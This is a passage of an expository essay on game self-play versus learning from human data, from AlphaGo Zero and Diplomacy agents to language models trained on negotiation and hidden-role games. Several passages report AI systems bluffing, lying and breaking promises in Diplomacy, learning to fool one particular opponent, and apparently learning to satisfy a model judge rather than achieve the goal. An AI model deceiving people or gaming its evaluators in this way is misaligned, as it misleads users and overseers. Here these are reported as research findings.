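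The 100–0 score overstates how much AlphaGo Zero gained from training without human games, because it also had a better design. In separate tests, a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Silver and colleagues therefore made a fairer comparison by training a network of the same design to predict moves from a database of human games.

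The human-trained network correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. But the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting training from scratch. Its network also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

This result compares self-play with pure imitation, so it doesn't show whether human games help a program that then trains by self-play. AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but also human games and hand-designed features, is a closer test. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, but lost by 89 games to 11 to a larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. Self-play also worked in other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, given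 only the rules, surpassed the best human players at chess and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours.

### Why a program can beat people without studying them

Game theory explains why ignorance of human play does so little harm in these games. Let u(π, σ) be a player's average payoff when the player uses strategy π and the opponent uses σ. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value,

V = max_π min_σ u(π, σ)

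which is the best average result that the player can guarantee against any opponent. A strategy π* that achieves this maximum earns at least V whatever σ is. In a balanced game V is zero, so π* at least breaks even against a copy of itself, a grandmaster or a beginner. Its designer does not need to know how people play, because human strategies are among the σ that the guarantee already covers. Sound self-play methods approach such a strategy, given enough computing power.

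*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a program playing a zero-sum game against a person who makes a mistake. The program chooses the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, the most a competent opponent would allow. The person plays badly, and the program gets 7. In a zero-sum game, an opponent's error never reduces the program's score below the guaranteed minimum.

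The guarantee is modest, because a strategy that is safe against every opponent may not fully exploit any of them. Random play in rock-paper-scissors, for example, cannot be exploited but only breaks even on average. This matters less in Go, where even professionals make many moves slightly worse than the best available, so a program that avoids such mistakes comes out ahead.

### StarCraft and the problem of exploration

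The theory describes what self-play will eventually find, but not how long the search will take. In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only part of the map. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at every step, and a match lasts thousands of steps.

DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, started from recordings of human matches. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. Aircraft might work better, but at first the agent would use them clumsily and lose more often, so reinforcement learning would push it back to ground units. The agent is also very unlikely to find by chance the long sequence of actions needed to build aircraft and use them well. Human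 players have already found many such strategies, and their recorded matches show how to carry them out.

The team used the recordings in three ways. It first trained the agents to imitate human actions. During reinforcement learning, it penalised them for straying far from the imitating agent's choices, and sometimes rewarded them for following a particular person's strategy, such as the order in which that person had put up buildings. To measure how much each use mattered, the researchers trained agents in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. The table gives ratings on a scale where a player that never acts scores 0 and the weakest built-in opponent tested scores 418.

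| Use of human matches | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, self-play produced an agent worse than an opponent meant for novices. Training the agent to imitate humans first made it much stronger, but reinforcement learning then added little until the researchers kept the agent close to human play. The tests used limited training, so an agent without human data might have caught up with far more practice.

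After learning only by imitating people, AlphaStar reached an average rating of 3,699 on the public servers, above 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of competitive training in a league of almost 900 opponents, the final version reached 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the game's three races, above 99.8% of players. Some of the league opponents were trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents, so that the main agents would learn to fix them. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so the ratings do not measure how it would have fared against people who could study it over many matches.

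StarCraft agents needed human data because the search was so large, not because of anything particular to people, so better methods can reduce that need. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a simpler real-time strategy game with plain self-play, rewarding it only for winning. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

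### Learning to bluff without human examples

Players can see the whole board in Go and chess, so success at these games is weak evidence of the social skills Humphrey had in mind. Stratego is a closer test of those skills. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, so a player can advance a weak piece as if it were strong.

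Bluffing makes a move much harder to judge. If a player attacks only with strong pieces, every attack gives away the piece's rank, and the opponent will retreat. If the player attacks with weak pieces too often, the opponent will stand and fight. The value of an attack therefore depends on what the player would have done with other pieces in the same place. A good strategy has to get the proportion of strong to weak attacks right across more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

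In 2022 DeepMind's program DeepNash reached the level of human experts through self-play. It ranked third among players on the Gravon games site, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a much stronger program, Ataraxos, which also learned entirely through self-play and cost a few thousand dollars to train.

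Ataraxos has a network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from the moves so far. Before each move, the program draws several possible arrangements from this network, plays out its options under each, and shifts towards the options that turn out best. The network's training data came from games between copies of Ataraxos, so it included no information about how people tend to hide their flags.

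Ataraxos won 15 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with four draws and one loss. The match lasted three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses between games, and the team had told him that the program would not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of accounts of reinforcement learning, describes an earlier case in poker, where the program Libratus beat champion players in 2017 with very large bets that were not part of top-level play at the time. A program can therefore learn through competition to bluff better than people do, without human examples. But this is bluffing in a narrow sense, because the program balances how often it takes each action and can do this without modeling what a particular opponent fears or hopes for.

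### Why partners are different

The guarantee no longer holds when players need to coordinate. Suppose two people walk towards each other in a corridor. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and each gets 1 point. Otherwise they collide and get nothing. Suppose also that people keep left 95% of the time.

An agent that practises with copies of itself will settle on one side, and from then on it will score a perfect 1 in training. Nothing in the game favours either side, so chance decides which one it is. When the agent meets people, its expected score is

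0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5

An imitator that always makes the most common human choice, keeping left, scores 0.95. One that keeps left as often as people do, 95% of the time, scores 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. More self-play would not help the self-play agent catch up, because it already plays perfectly with copies of itself.

"Everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" are both Nash equilibria, but a player who keeps left gets nothing when paired with one who keeps right. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game against every opponent, including one who follows a different equilibrium.

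The disadvantage grows with the number of conventions. If a task succeeds only when the partners agree on ten independent choices like this one, the self-play agent matches its human partner on all ten about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰) and the imitator about 60% (0.95¹⁰). A language involves thousands of such conventions. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) points out that agents who developed a language through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

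The agent lacks information about people. It could learn this by playing with people, but that is slow, so researchers mostly use records of human play.

Good results in cooperative games can hide this problem when all the partners are copies of the same agent. Ataraxos's developers also achieved the best scores so far in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Those scores measure how well the agents play with each other, not with people. Carroll and colleagues mention earlier Hanabi agents that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was safe to play, which no human partner would immediately understand.

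### Cooking with people in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested the argument in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each soup they serve earns the pair 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens that were awkward to share, with narrow passages or with ingredients on the wrong side of a counter.

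The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in a population whose members played with one another. To train a third kind of agent, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a simple network to imitate the players. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with this imitator as its partner. The agent learned how to play with a partner that behaved roughly like a person, rather than learning to copy people itself.

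The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves. When the researchers paired them with a separate model that imitated human players, their scores fell sharply, often below those of an agent that only imitated people. The agent that had trained with a human-imitating partner did much better. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because a slower partner limits what any pair can achieve. To allow for this, the researchers also trained an agent with the test partner itself, and the self-play agents scored well below that agent too.

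Sixty people then played with the agents online. The agent trained with a partner that imitated people did better than the self-play agents in three of the kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In some cases, it and its human partner also outscored pairs of people. The differences were smaller than in simulation, apparently because people worked out the agents' habits and adjusted to them.

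Those habits were often trivial. One kitchen had two pots, but the self-play agents used only the top one. When a person started to fill the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents would usually go only one way round, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Neither habit is a mistake when both players are agents that share it.

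Carroll's team considered another explanation, that practising with an erratic partner makes an agent more robust whether or not the partner resembles people. They thought this unlikely because training in a varied population had not solved the problem. Later work gives the explanation more support. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), a program generated deliberately different ways of cooperating and trained an agent to work with all of them. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people scored higher with this agent than with an expert human partner.

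Varied training partners can thus replace human data when there are few ways to cooperate and a program can generate most of them. This works less well when people pursue goals that the training partners did not. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup scores best but a player may dislike onions and gather only tomatoes. An agent trained with many capable partners, all playing for the highest score, still put onions in the tomato soup, which made it worthless.

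### Diplomacy from scratch

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win. They write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. An army can rarely advance without support from another, so players have to cooperate with neighbours whom they will later want to attack. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

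Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) at Facebook, now Meta, built DORA, an agent that learned no-press Diplomacy entirely from self-play. On each turn, DORA considers a set of plausible orders for every player, computes an approximate equilibrium among them, and looks for new orders that would do better against it. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, the researchers first tested it on a two-player version with only France and Austria, which keeps the vast number of possible orders but removes the need for partners. Against top human players, DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and scored 73% in its 13 games as France, the harder side.

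Even there, DORA was far from the ideal strategy π*. Another agent trained solely to beat it won about 90% of the time.

In the full game, equally good players would average one-seventh of the points, or 14.3%. The table shows the score of one agent playing against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. The "human-start agent" began with networks trained on human games and improved by self-play, but its developers never updated the part that proposes moves during self-play, so it kept considering the moves people would consider.

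| Single agent | The other six players | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |

When all the other players were copies of DORA, SearchBot got almost nothing. But when DORA played among six human-like players, it did slightly worse than average. Two separately trained versions of DORA also did badly when they played with each other, although they differed only in the random numbers used in training. The trouble therefore came from each group having its own conventions about such things as which unit attacks and which supports, rather than from people being irrational or human play being especially subtle. An order to support an attack is worthless unless it matches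 the attack exactly, so an outsider's help is wasted and no one helps the outsider.

The game is still zero-sum in that the players divide a fixed total, but the guarantee fails because with more than two players, some can gain together at the others' expense. In practice, this failure matters more in games that reward such alliances. Self-play still produced a superhuman program for six-player poker, where players have little opportunity to help one another.

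### Seeking reward while staying close to human play

Imitation alone gives the right conventions but copies people's mistakes, and pure reward-seeking does the reverse. Human-regularised methods combine them. Let τ(a) be the probability that a network trained on human games gives to action a, and Q(a) the action's expected value. The agent chooses the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)]

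The left-hand sum is the expected reward. The other measures how far the agent departs from human play, and λ sets the price of departing. The solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

This is also the formula for training language models on preferences, with human play in the role of the base model.

Suppose people choose one action 90% of the time and another 10%, so τ = (0.9, 0.1), but the unpopular action is worth more, with Q = (1, 1.5). At λ = 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of the unpopular action by e^(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7, and the agent chooses it 23% of the time. At λ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the agent chooses it 94% of the time. The agent imitates people when λ is very large and shifts to the most valuable action as λ approaches zero. For any positive λ, the agent never chooses an action that people never choose, however valuable it is.

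In Diplomacy, Q, the value of an order, depends on what the other six players do. The planner therefore repeatedly updates each player's choices in turn, while keeping all of them close to human play. The resulting values apply to games among human-like players, whereas DORA's values were correct only when all the other players were also DORA agents.

Bakhtin and colleagues used this planner during self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. They assumed that some players imitate typical human play closely while others pursue their own advantage more freely, so they drew each player's λ from a range of values. Diplodocus itself then played with a very low λ, treating the other players as more conventional than it was.

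The team tested its agents in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The table shows the agents' results among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Agent | Training | Rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play near human play, higher λ | 1 | 27% |
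| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play near human play, lower λ | 3 | 26% |
| BRBot | Practice against imitations of people | 6 | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play only | 32 | 13% |

The margins of error are about 4 percentage points, so the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than BRBot, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is too wide to be luck. Three human experts judged the games without knowing which agent was which. All three rated a version of Diplodocus the strongest agent and chose a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

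Another comparison is more relevant to language models, which also start from human data and then go through reinforcement learning. One agent started with human-trained networks, which self-play could then change freely. Its play drifted away from human play during training, and it scored only 15% in a mixed group of agents, compared with 28–29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. In Diplomacy, a human starting point is not enough, because unrestricted self-play can erase the conventions the agent started with. Diplodocus-High became much stronger while still predicting human moves nearly as well as a pure imitator. AlphaGo Zero could not have done both, and did not need to, because it only had to win.

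### Whether Cicero won by strategy or by talk

In the full version of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private between turns, proposing alliances, making promises and lying. Meta's program Cicero, announced in 2022, was the first to negotiate well in ordinary English. Like Diplodocus, Cicero uses a planner that stays close to human play. The planner chooses moves for Cicero and for the player it is talking to, and a language model trained on messages between human players writes messages that fit those moves. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

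*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Cicero's success at Diplomacy came from its messages or its moves, after many reports had taken that success to mean it had mastered negotiation. The first experiment was 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Results were similar whether those three could converse fully, send only messages about game moves, or send only random messages from old games. The best form of communication was worth about 0.2 supply centres more than random messages, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8.

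This experiment probably understates the value of dialogue. Copies of Cicero share a planner and a model of human play, so they can anticipate one another without exchanging messages. People cannot see Cicero's plans, so they may learn more from its messages.

The team also organised 24 games in which people filled two to four of the seven places and Cicero played the rest. Cicero won 20 of the games. Its average final count of supply centres was higher than people's for each of the seven powers. The gap was very wide for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and negligible for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

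To measure persuasion, the researchers asked players to enter their intended moves before they began talking. Cicero's program already recorded its own. A suggestion counted as persuasive if a player then made the suggested move and had not originally planned it. If a player agreed to a move but did not make it, that counted as a broken commitment. Software extracted the suggestions and promises from the messages.

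| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

People and Cicero each tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with one another about twice as often as Cicero did with them. Cicero broke fewer promises than people did, yet people marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. People were poor at detecting lies, spotting only five of the 45 that players admitted sending to other people.

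The figures for broken commitments are unreliable, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real. The software was right about persuasion 81% of the time. A larger problem is that the players knew some of their opponents were programs and became good at telling which. They may have ignored Cicero's suggestions because they recognised it, not because it argued badly. Players in the 2022 league were not warned that they might face a program, and Cicero may have been more persuasive there.

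The study still makes it hard to attribute Cicero's victories mainly to its messages. Meta's researchers had improved its moves through self-play, which rewarded moves that led to more supply centres. Its messages came from a model trained to imitate what human players write, and that model was never rewarded for changing people's minds. After this training, Cicero was better than most people at choosing moves but worse at communicating with other players.

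## Competitive self-play applied to language models

Cicero's language model only imitated people's messages. Since then, some language models have learned from the results of games played in words, often against copies of themselves. These models had already learned from human text, so the experiments can show what competition adds. Sutskever thinks self-play is good only for a narrow set of skills such as negotiation, but most experiments so far have measured mathematical ability.

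### One model in both seats

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three two-player zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation over resources. One model plays both seats. On each turn it receives the state of the game and a description of its role, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a move. The only reward comes at the end of the game, when the winning seat gets 1 and the losing seat gets −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Training makes everything the model wrote as the winner more likely and everything it wrote as the loser less likely.

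The seats are often unequal, because moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe. The method therefore keeps a separate running average b of past results for each role in each game. After every game, b becomes 0.95b + 0.05R. The update then uses

A = R − b(game, role)

in place of R. Suppose the first player wins nine games in ten and loses the other, so that b is 0.8 for the first seat and −0.8 for the second. A win from the first seat then counts for only 0.2, while a win from the second counts for 1.8. The average direction of the updates stays the same, because b does not depend on what the model wrote in that game. But the updates become less noisy: the average of A² is 0.36, whereas the average of R² is 1.

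Without these baselines, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, leaving bare answers such as "bet", and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which is worse here because every game trains the same weights towards opposite goals. The training record fits this explanation, since the size of the updates swung erratically before falling to nearly zero, but the explanation doesn't account for why the model lost its reasoning in particular.

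### What SPIRAL improved

The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks before and after training. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games.

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
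| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Six of the benchmarks test mathematics, the other two test science and general knowledge, and none tests social skill. The "expert" games in the imitation column came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing against itself. The comparison therefore shows that small models learned more from playing than from copying a bigger model's wins, but it doesn't test how much they would learn from human examples.

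Liu and colleagues also tried opponents that do not learn. Training collapsed against an opponent that made random moves. Training against two fixed language models helped at first and then levelled off. A model trained against one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning no games against it to winning 62.5%, while a self-play model won 51–52% against its own recent versions throughout. Liu and colleagues take the rising win rate as a sign that the first model was exploiting a static opponent. Ordinary learning would also raise the win rate, so the smaller benchmark gains from training against fixed models are better evidence for their view.

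SPIRAL's results on games suggest a more modest benefit from self-play. Averaged over six games, the base model won 18.7% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the version trained by self-play on all three training games won 59.5%. But the instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without this training. In the negotiation game, the instruction-tuned model won 46.2% and the self-play model won 33.2%, even though the self-play model had trained on that game.

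A version trained only on tic-tac-toe also rose from 49.6% to 79.9% at an unfamiliar game called Truth and Deception. Both players see the whole board in tic-tac-toe, so this version had no practice at reading or misleading an opponent. It probably gained something more general, such as the habit of working through a position before answering. GPT-4.1 classified the trained models' reasoning and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions late in training. This kind of reasoning is useful against an opponent, but a model could also learn it from puzzles.

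### More games, and a larger share for imitation

SPIRAL uses only three games, so *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write more. One model designs a game, and another programs it inside a fixed template that handles rewards and hidden information. A model from a different family then programs the same game from its description alone, and the pipeline rejects the game if the two versions ever differ on who won. This produced 26 new games, bringing the total to 29 game families with SPIRAL's three.

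Qwen3-4B-Base first learned to imitate the reasoning and moves of Qwen3-32B as the larger model played these games against itself. This raised the smaller model's mean score on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. It then played against copies of itself, which raised the score to 64.9. Imitation thus accounted for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained, and self-play for 2.4. On three other models, self-play added 2.8, 0.9 and 0.3 points.

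Even those gains depended on a new way of computing the baseline. Each of the hundreds of variants comes up too rarely for its own running average to be reliable, so Li and colleagues pooled results from related games. With SPIRAL's baseline, self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score only from 62.5 to 62.7.

The order of the stages affects these figures, because the second stage had less left to improve. SPIRAL's gain of 10.5 points came from self-play alone. Still, a model can evidently get most of the benefit by predicting a record of someone else's games, much as it learned from human text in pretraining. The record had to include the reasoning, though. When Li and colleagues kept only the moves, the score fell to 28.8, well below the model's starting score.

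### Training on conversations

Conversations seldom have a winner, so researchers who train models directly in social skills have to decide who scores them. Many use SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which two models play characters with private goals. In one scenario, Samuel wants Mia to join a weekend trip she has already declined.

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in this environment. The model first imitated conversations between two copies of GPT-4, then the best-rated fifth of conversations between two copies of itself. GPT-4 wrote the scenarios and chose the conversations for training. The second stage is self-play only loosely, because the model learned from its own successes without pressure from a rival to improve. The table shows how well each model achieved its character's goal, on a scale of 0 to 10, in 28 conversations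 with GPT-3.5 on hard scenarios.

| Model | GPT-4's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.25 | 2.89 |
| Trained on its own conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 |
| Trained on both, GPT-4's first | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 |

GPT-4 rated the small model almost as highly as itself, but human raters scored the model about a point below GPT-4. The model's improvement over Mistral-7B was 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings and 1.40 in human ratings. With so few conversations, the improvement in human ratings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model probably learned, in part, how to satisfy GPT-4.

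The same concern applies to OMAR, a method described in *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi et al., 2026). One model plays every participant in a conversation and learns by reinforcement from a score at the end. In SOTOPIA, GPT-5 gave that score and GPT-5-Chat judged the final tests. The trained model did moderately better than its starting model on the qualities GPT-5 had rewarded, and improved more on others, especially seeking compromise.

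In one example of this skill, a character who wants fried chicken tonight promises his health-conscious friend a salad bar tomorrow. The simulation ends with the conversation, so he never has to keep the promise and his friend never finds out whether he does. If they were people who would meet again, the friend would have less reason to accept the promise if he had broken the last one.

### Hidden roles

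Werewolf is a party game that combines open conversation with a clear result. A few players are secretly werewolves, and the villagers try to identify them and vote them out. Jiang and colleagues also used OMAR to train a 4-billion-parameter model on this game, giving players on the winning side a reward of 1, or 0.75 if they were eliminated early. The werewolf side's win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when the trained model played it.

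One side wins every game however badly both sides play, so the winners' worst remarks get the same reward as their best. As a result, the models learned to repeat the instructions, mix languages and copy other players. To counter this, Jiang and colleagues first had the model imitate games by human experts, then used GPT-5 to withhold the reward from unnatural turns, and stopped training when the quality fell. Training usually failed without these measures. The Werewolf players therefore began by copying people, although the paper presents social intelligence as emerging without human supervision.

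In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Werewolf and two other hidden-role games, using only the rules to decide the reward, without a judge. They then tested it on those games and three unfamiliar ones against Gemma 3 27B, which was much stronger than the Qwen3 model before training.

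| Stage | Wins, trained games | Wins, unfamiliar games |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| With a strategy guide by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitating winners | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |

This is the best evidence so far that learning from results can improve social play beyond what imitation achieves. On the unfamiliar games, imitation made almost no difference, while reinforcement learning added about 15 points. Players that had to find the hidden opponents also did better against Qwen3.8-27B, a model they had not played before. Players that had to stay hidden had apparently learned to fool Gemma in particular, since they won 37.5% of games against Qwen3.8-27B both before and after reinforcement learning.

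The gains on unfamiliar games shrank from 54.4% to 44.7% with further training, and a second run peaked at 51.4% before falling back to 38.1%. Most of the improvement across 17 social games came from the hidden-role games. Model judges also found the trained models less believable than before training, mainly because the models copied whole sentences from other players. No people played or rated the games.

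The strongest model in this experiment trained against a fixed opponent, Gemma, rather than through self-play. It controlled one seat, with unchanging copies as teammates. In self-play, one model controlled both teams and reached 68.6% on the trained games within 40 steps without training against Gemma, but at about step 90 its answers began running to the length limit. The model trained against Gemma may have had an advantage because Gemma was also the test opponent.

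### Fixed opponents and familiar partners

The results in *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) point the other way. The study trained Qwen3-4B by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, a small version of the cooperative card game. A model that practised tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert became better at tic-tac-toe than one trained by self-play, but worse at Connect Four and Hanabi. A model that practised poker against a fixed expert scored zero on all five other games. A failure this complete suggests that the model's output had broken down, not just that it had learned a narrow strategy.

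The two results may be compatible. In MARSHAL, the learner played each fixed opponent at a single small game, whereas Gemma played three different games in open conversation, which gave the learner more variety. How varied an opponent's play is may matter more than whether it is a copy of the learner, as the Overcooked experiments also suggested.

Self-play improved MARSHAL's results on more complex games by up to 28.7%. Its Hanabi scores came from games between copies of the model, so they may depend on conventions that no outsider would understand. The researchers therefore also tested whether the model worked better with others on mathematics and science questions, which are scored against an answer key.

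| Setting | Qwen3-4B | MARSHAL |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60.74 | 62.79 |
| Debating before a judge | 72.45 | 75.96 |
| Cooperating in a team | 79.14 | 82.15 |

The gains were only slightly larger in the two group settings, where larger gains would be expected if the model had learned something about working with others. The largest improvement on any benchmark in those settings was 10 points on a 30-question mathematics olympiad qualifier, or three more correct answers. Yuan and colleagues also report that the model learned to recognise a partner's intentions. Their evidence is a few passages of its reasoning, such as "Maybe they want me to play this card?", which any model trained on text about card games could write.

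### Creating an ability or bringing it out

If pretraining left the model with skills it seldom uses, a little practice at games might bring them out, and the improvement would be due mostly to text. He and colleagues write that researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks teaches new abilities or only makes models use existing ones more often. They cite Sarangi and Salam, who found that such training improved small models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks, but not when the structure of the tasks changed.

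The two possibilities are hard to separate, because a useful move has to turn up by chance before reinforcement learning can make it common. One test is to give the untrained model many attempts. If it makes the right move with probability p, it will make it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a bargaining experiment at Microsoft in which a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on six negotiation and scheduling tasks, with the value of the final deal as the reward. Before training, only 3% of the model's opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, and the rest left it no room to haggle. After training, 78% were below the target. Taking the initial 3% as p, the untrained model would make such an offer at least once in 100 attempts about 95% of the time, so training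 increased the frequency of a move the model could already make.

The model's average result rose from 0.389 to 0.619 on a scale from 0 to 1, about level with GPT-5.1, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.708. On the two price-bargaining tasks, Hua and colleagues first had the model imitate examples, because otherwise it would seldom have used the necessary tactics. They think training as a helpful assistant makes a model concede too early and reveal too much. If so, the pretrained model may have been able to haggle before post-training suppressed that ability. We can't tell from their experiment whether it was, because they started from a post-trained model.

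SPIRAL's results fit the same explanation. The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, but the two that had already been post-trained gained only 1.4 and 2.0. If competition taught something new, both groups should have needed it. GameSmith's imitation stage also reached 62.3 with only about 1,000 recorded games, after which more games hardly helped. That is very little text for learning to reason, but it may be enough for a model to learn when to use a skill it already has.

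Some results are harder to explain as training bringing out skills the model already had. Training against random opponents did not help SPIRAL's models, so practice at answering in the right format was not enough. In He's experiment, a strategy guide helped much less than reinforcement learning, though good advice should have brought out a dormant skill. Many small changes can also add up to play that the original model would almost never have produced from start to finish. The evidence favours the view that training brings out existing skill in mathematics, but there is too little evidence to decide for social skill.

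### A fair comparison

GameSmith comes closest to directly comparing games with other material. Li and colleagues had four models imitate the same teacher on the same number of tokens, varying only the teacher's task. The non-game problems were logic puzzles, tracking tasks and competition mathematics.

| Model | Before | SPIRAL's three games | Non-game problems | GameSmith's games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
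| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 70.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 42.7 | 53.7 | 47.9 |

Three of the models scored 1.7 to 3.3 points higher after training on the new games than after training on problems without an opponent, but Mistral-Nemo scored 5.8 points lower. Games are therefore a good source of practice that doesn't require people to supply the answers, but having an opponent doesn't seem to explain the benefit. The comparison still has two large gaps, because the models being trained only read about the games and never played them, and none of the 13 benchmarks tests social skill.

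A fair test would give several copies of one base model the same amount of compute. The first copy would play negotiation and hidden-role games against opponents that keep learning. The second would do reinforcement learning on problems without an opponent, including social ones with a checkable answer, such as working out from a transcript who the werewolves are. The third would continue pretraining on human text rich in bargaining and argument. It would train on more text than the first two, which must generate text before learning from it. A fourth copy would get no further training, and sampling it many times would show how often the base model already produces the right moves.

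All four copies would then bargain and play games against people they had never met, scored by the rules of each game. Each person would need to play several rounds, because the case for competition depends on opponents who adapt. If the first copy kept its lead after people had got used to it, competition would have taught it something that the other training did not. If the second did as well as the first, the benefit would come from practice at reasoning. If the third did, the original pretraining would have left some of the social knowledge in human text unlearned.

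## Whether a system trained on human text is held to human level

One of the copies in that comparison would keep learning only from human text. Under certain conditions, it could never do better than the people who wrote the text, because it only learns to do what they do. Language models do not meet all of those conditions.

### The ceiling on imitation

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, put the argument in mathematical form. Suppose k people all face the same kinds of situation. In situation x, person i gives answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x), and each answer earns some reward. A network that learns their answers perfectly, with no labels to show who gave which, ends up with the average of their probabilities:

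f(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

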